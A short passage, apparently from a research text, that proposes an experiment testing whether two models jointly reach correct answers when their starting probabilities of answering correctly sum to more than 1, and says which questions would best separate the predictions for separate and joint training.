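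A direct test of the boundary would record each model's starting probability of answering each question correctly, then check whether both models eventually get a question right exactly when their two probabilities sum to more than 1. The most informative questions would be those on which one model starts above 50% and the other below, because the predicted results of separate and joint training differ only on those questions.
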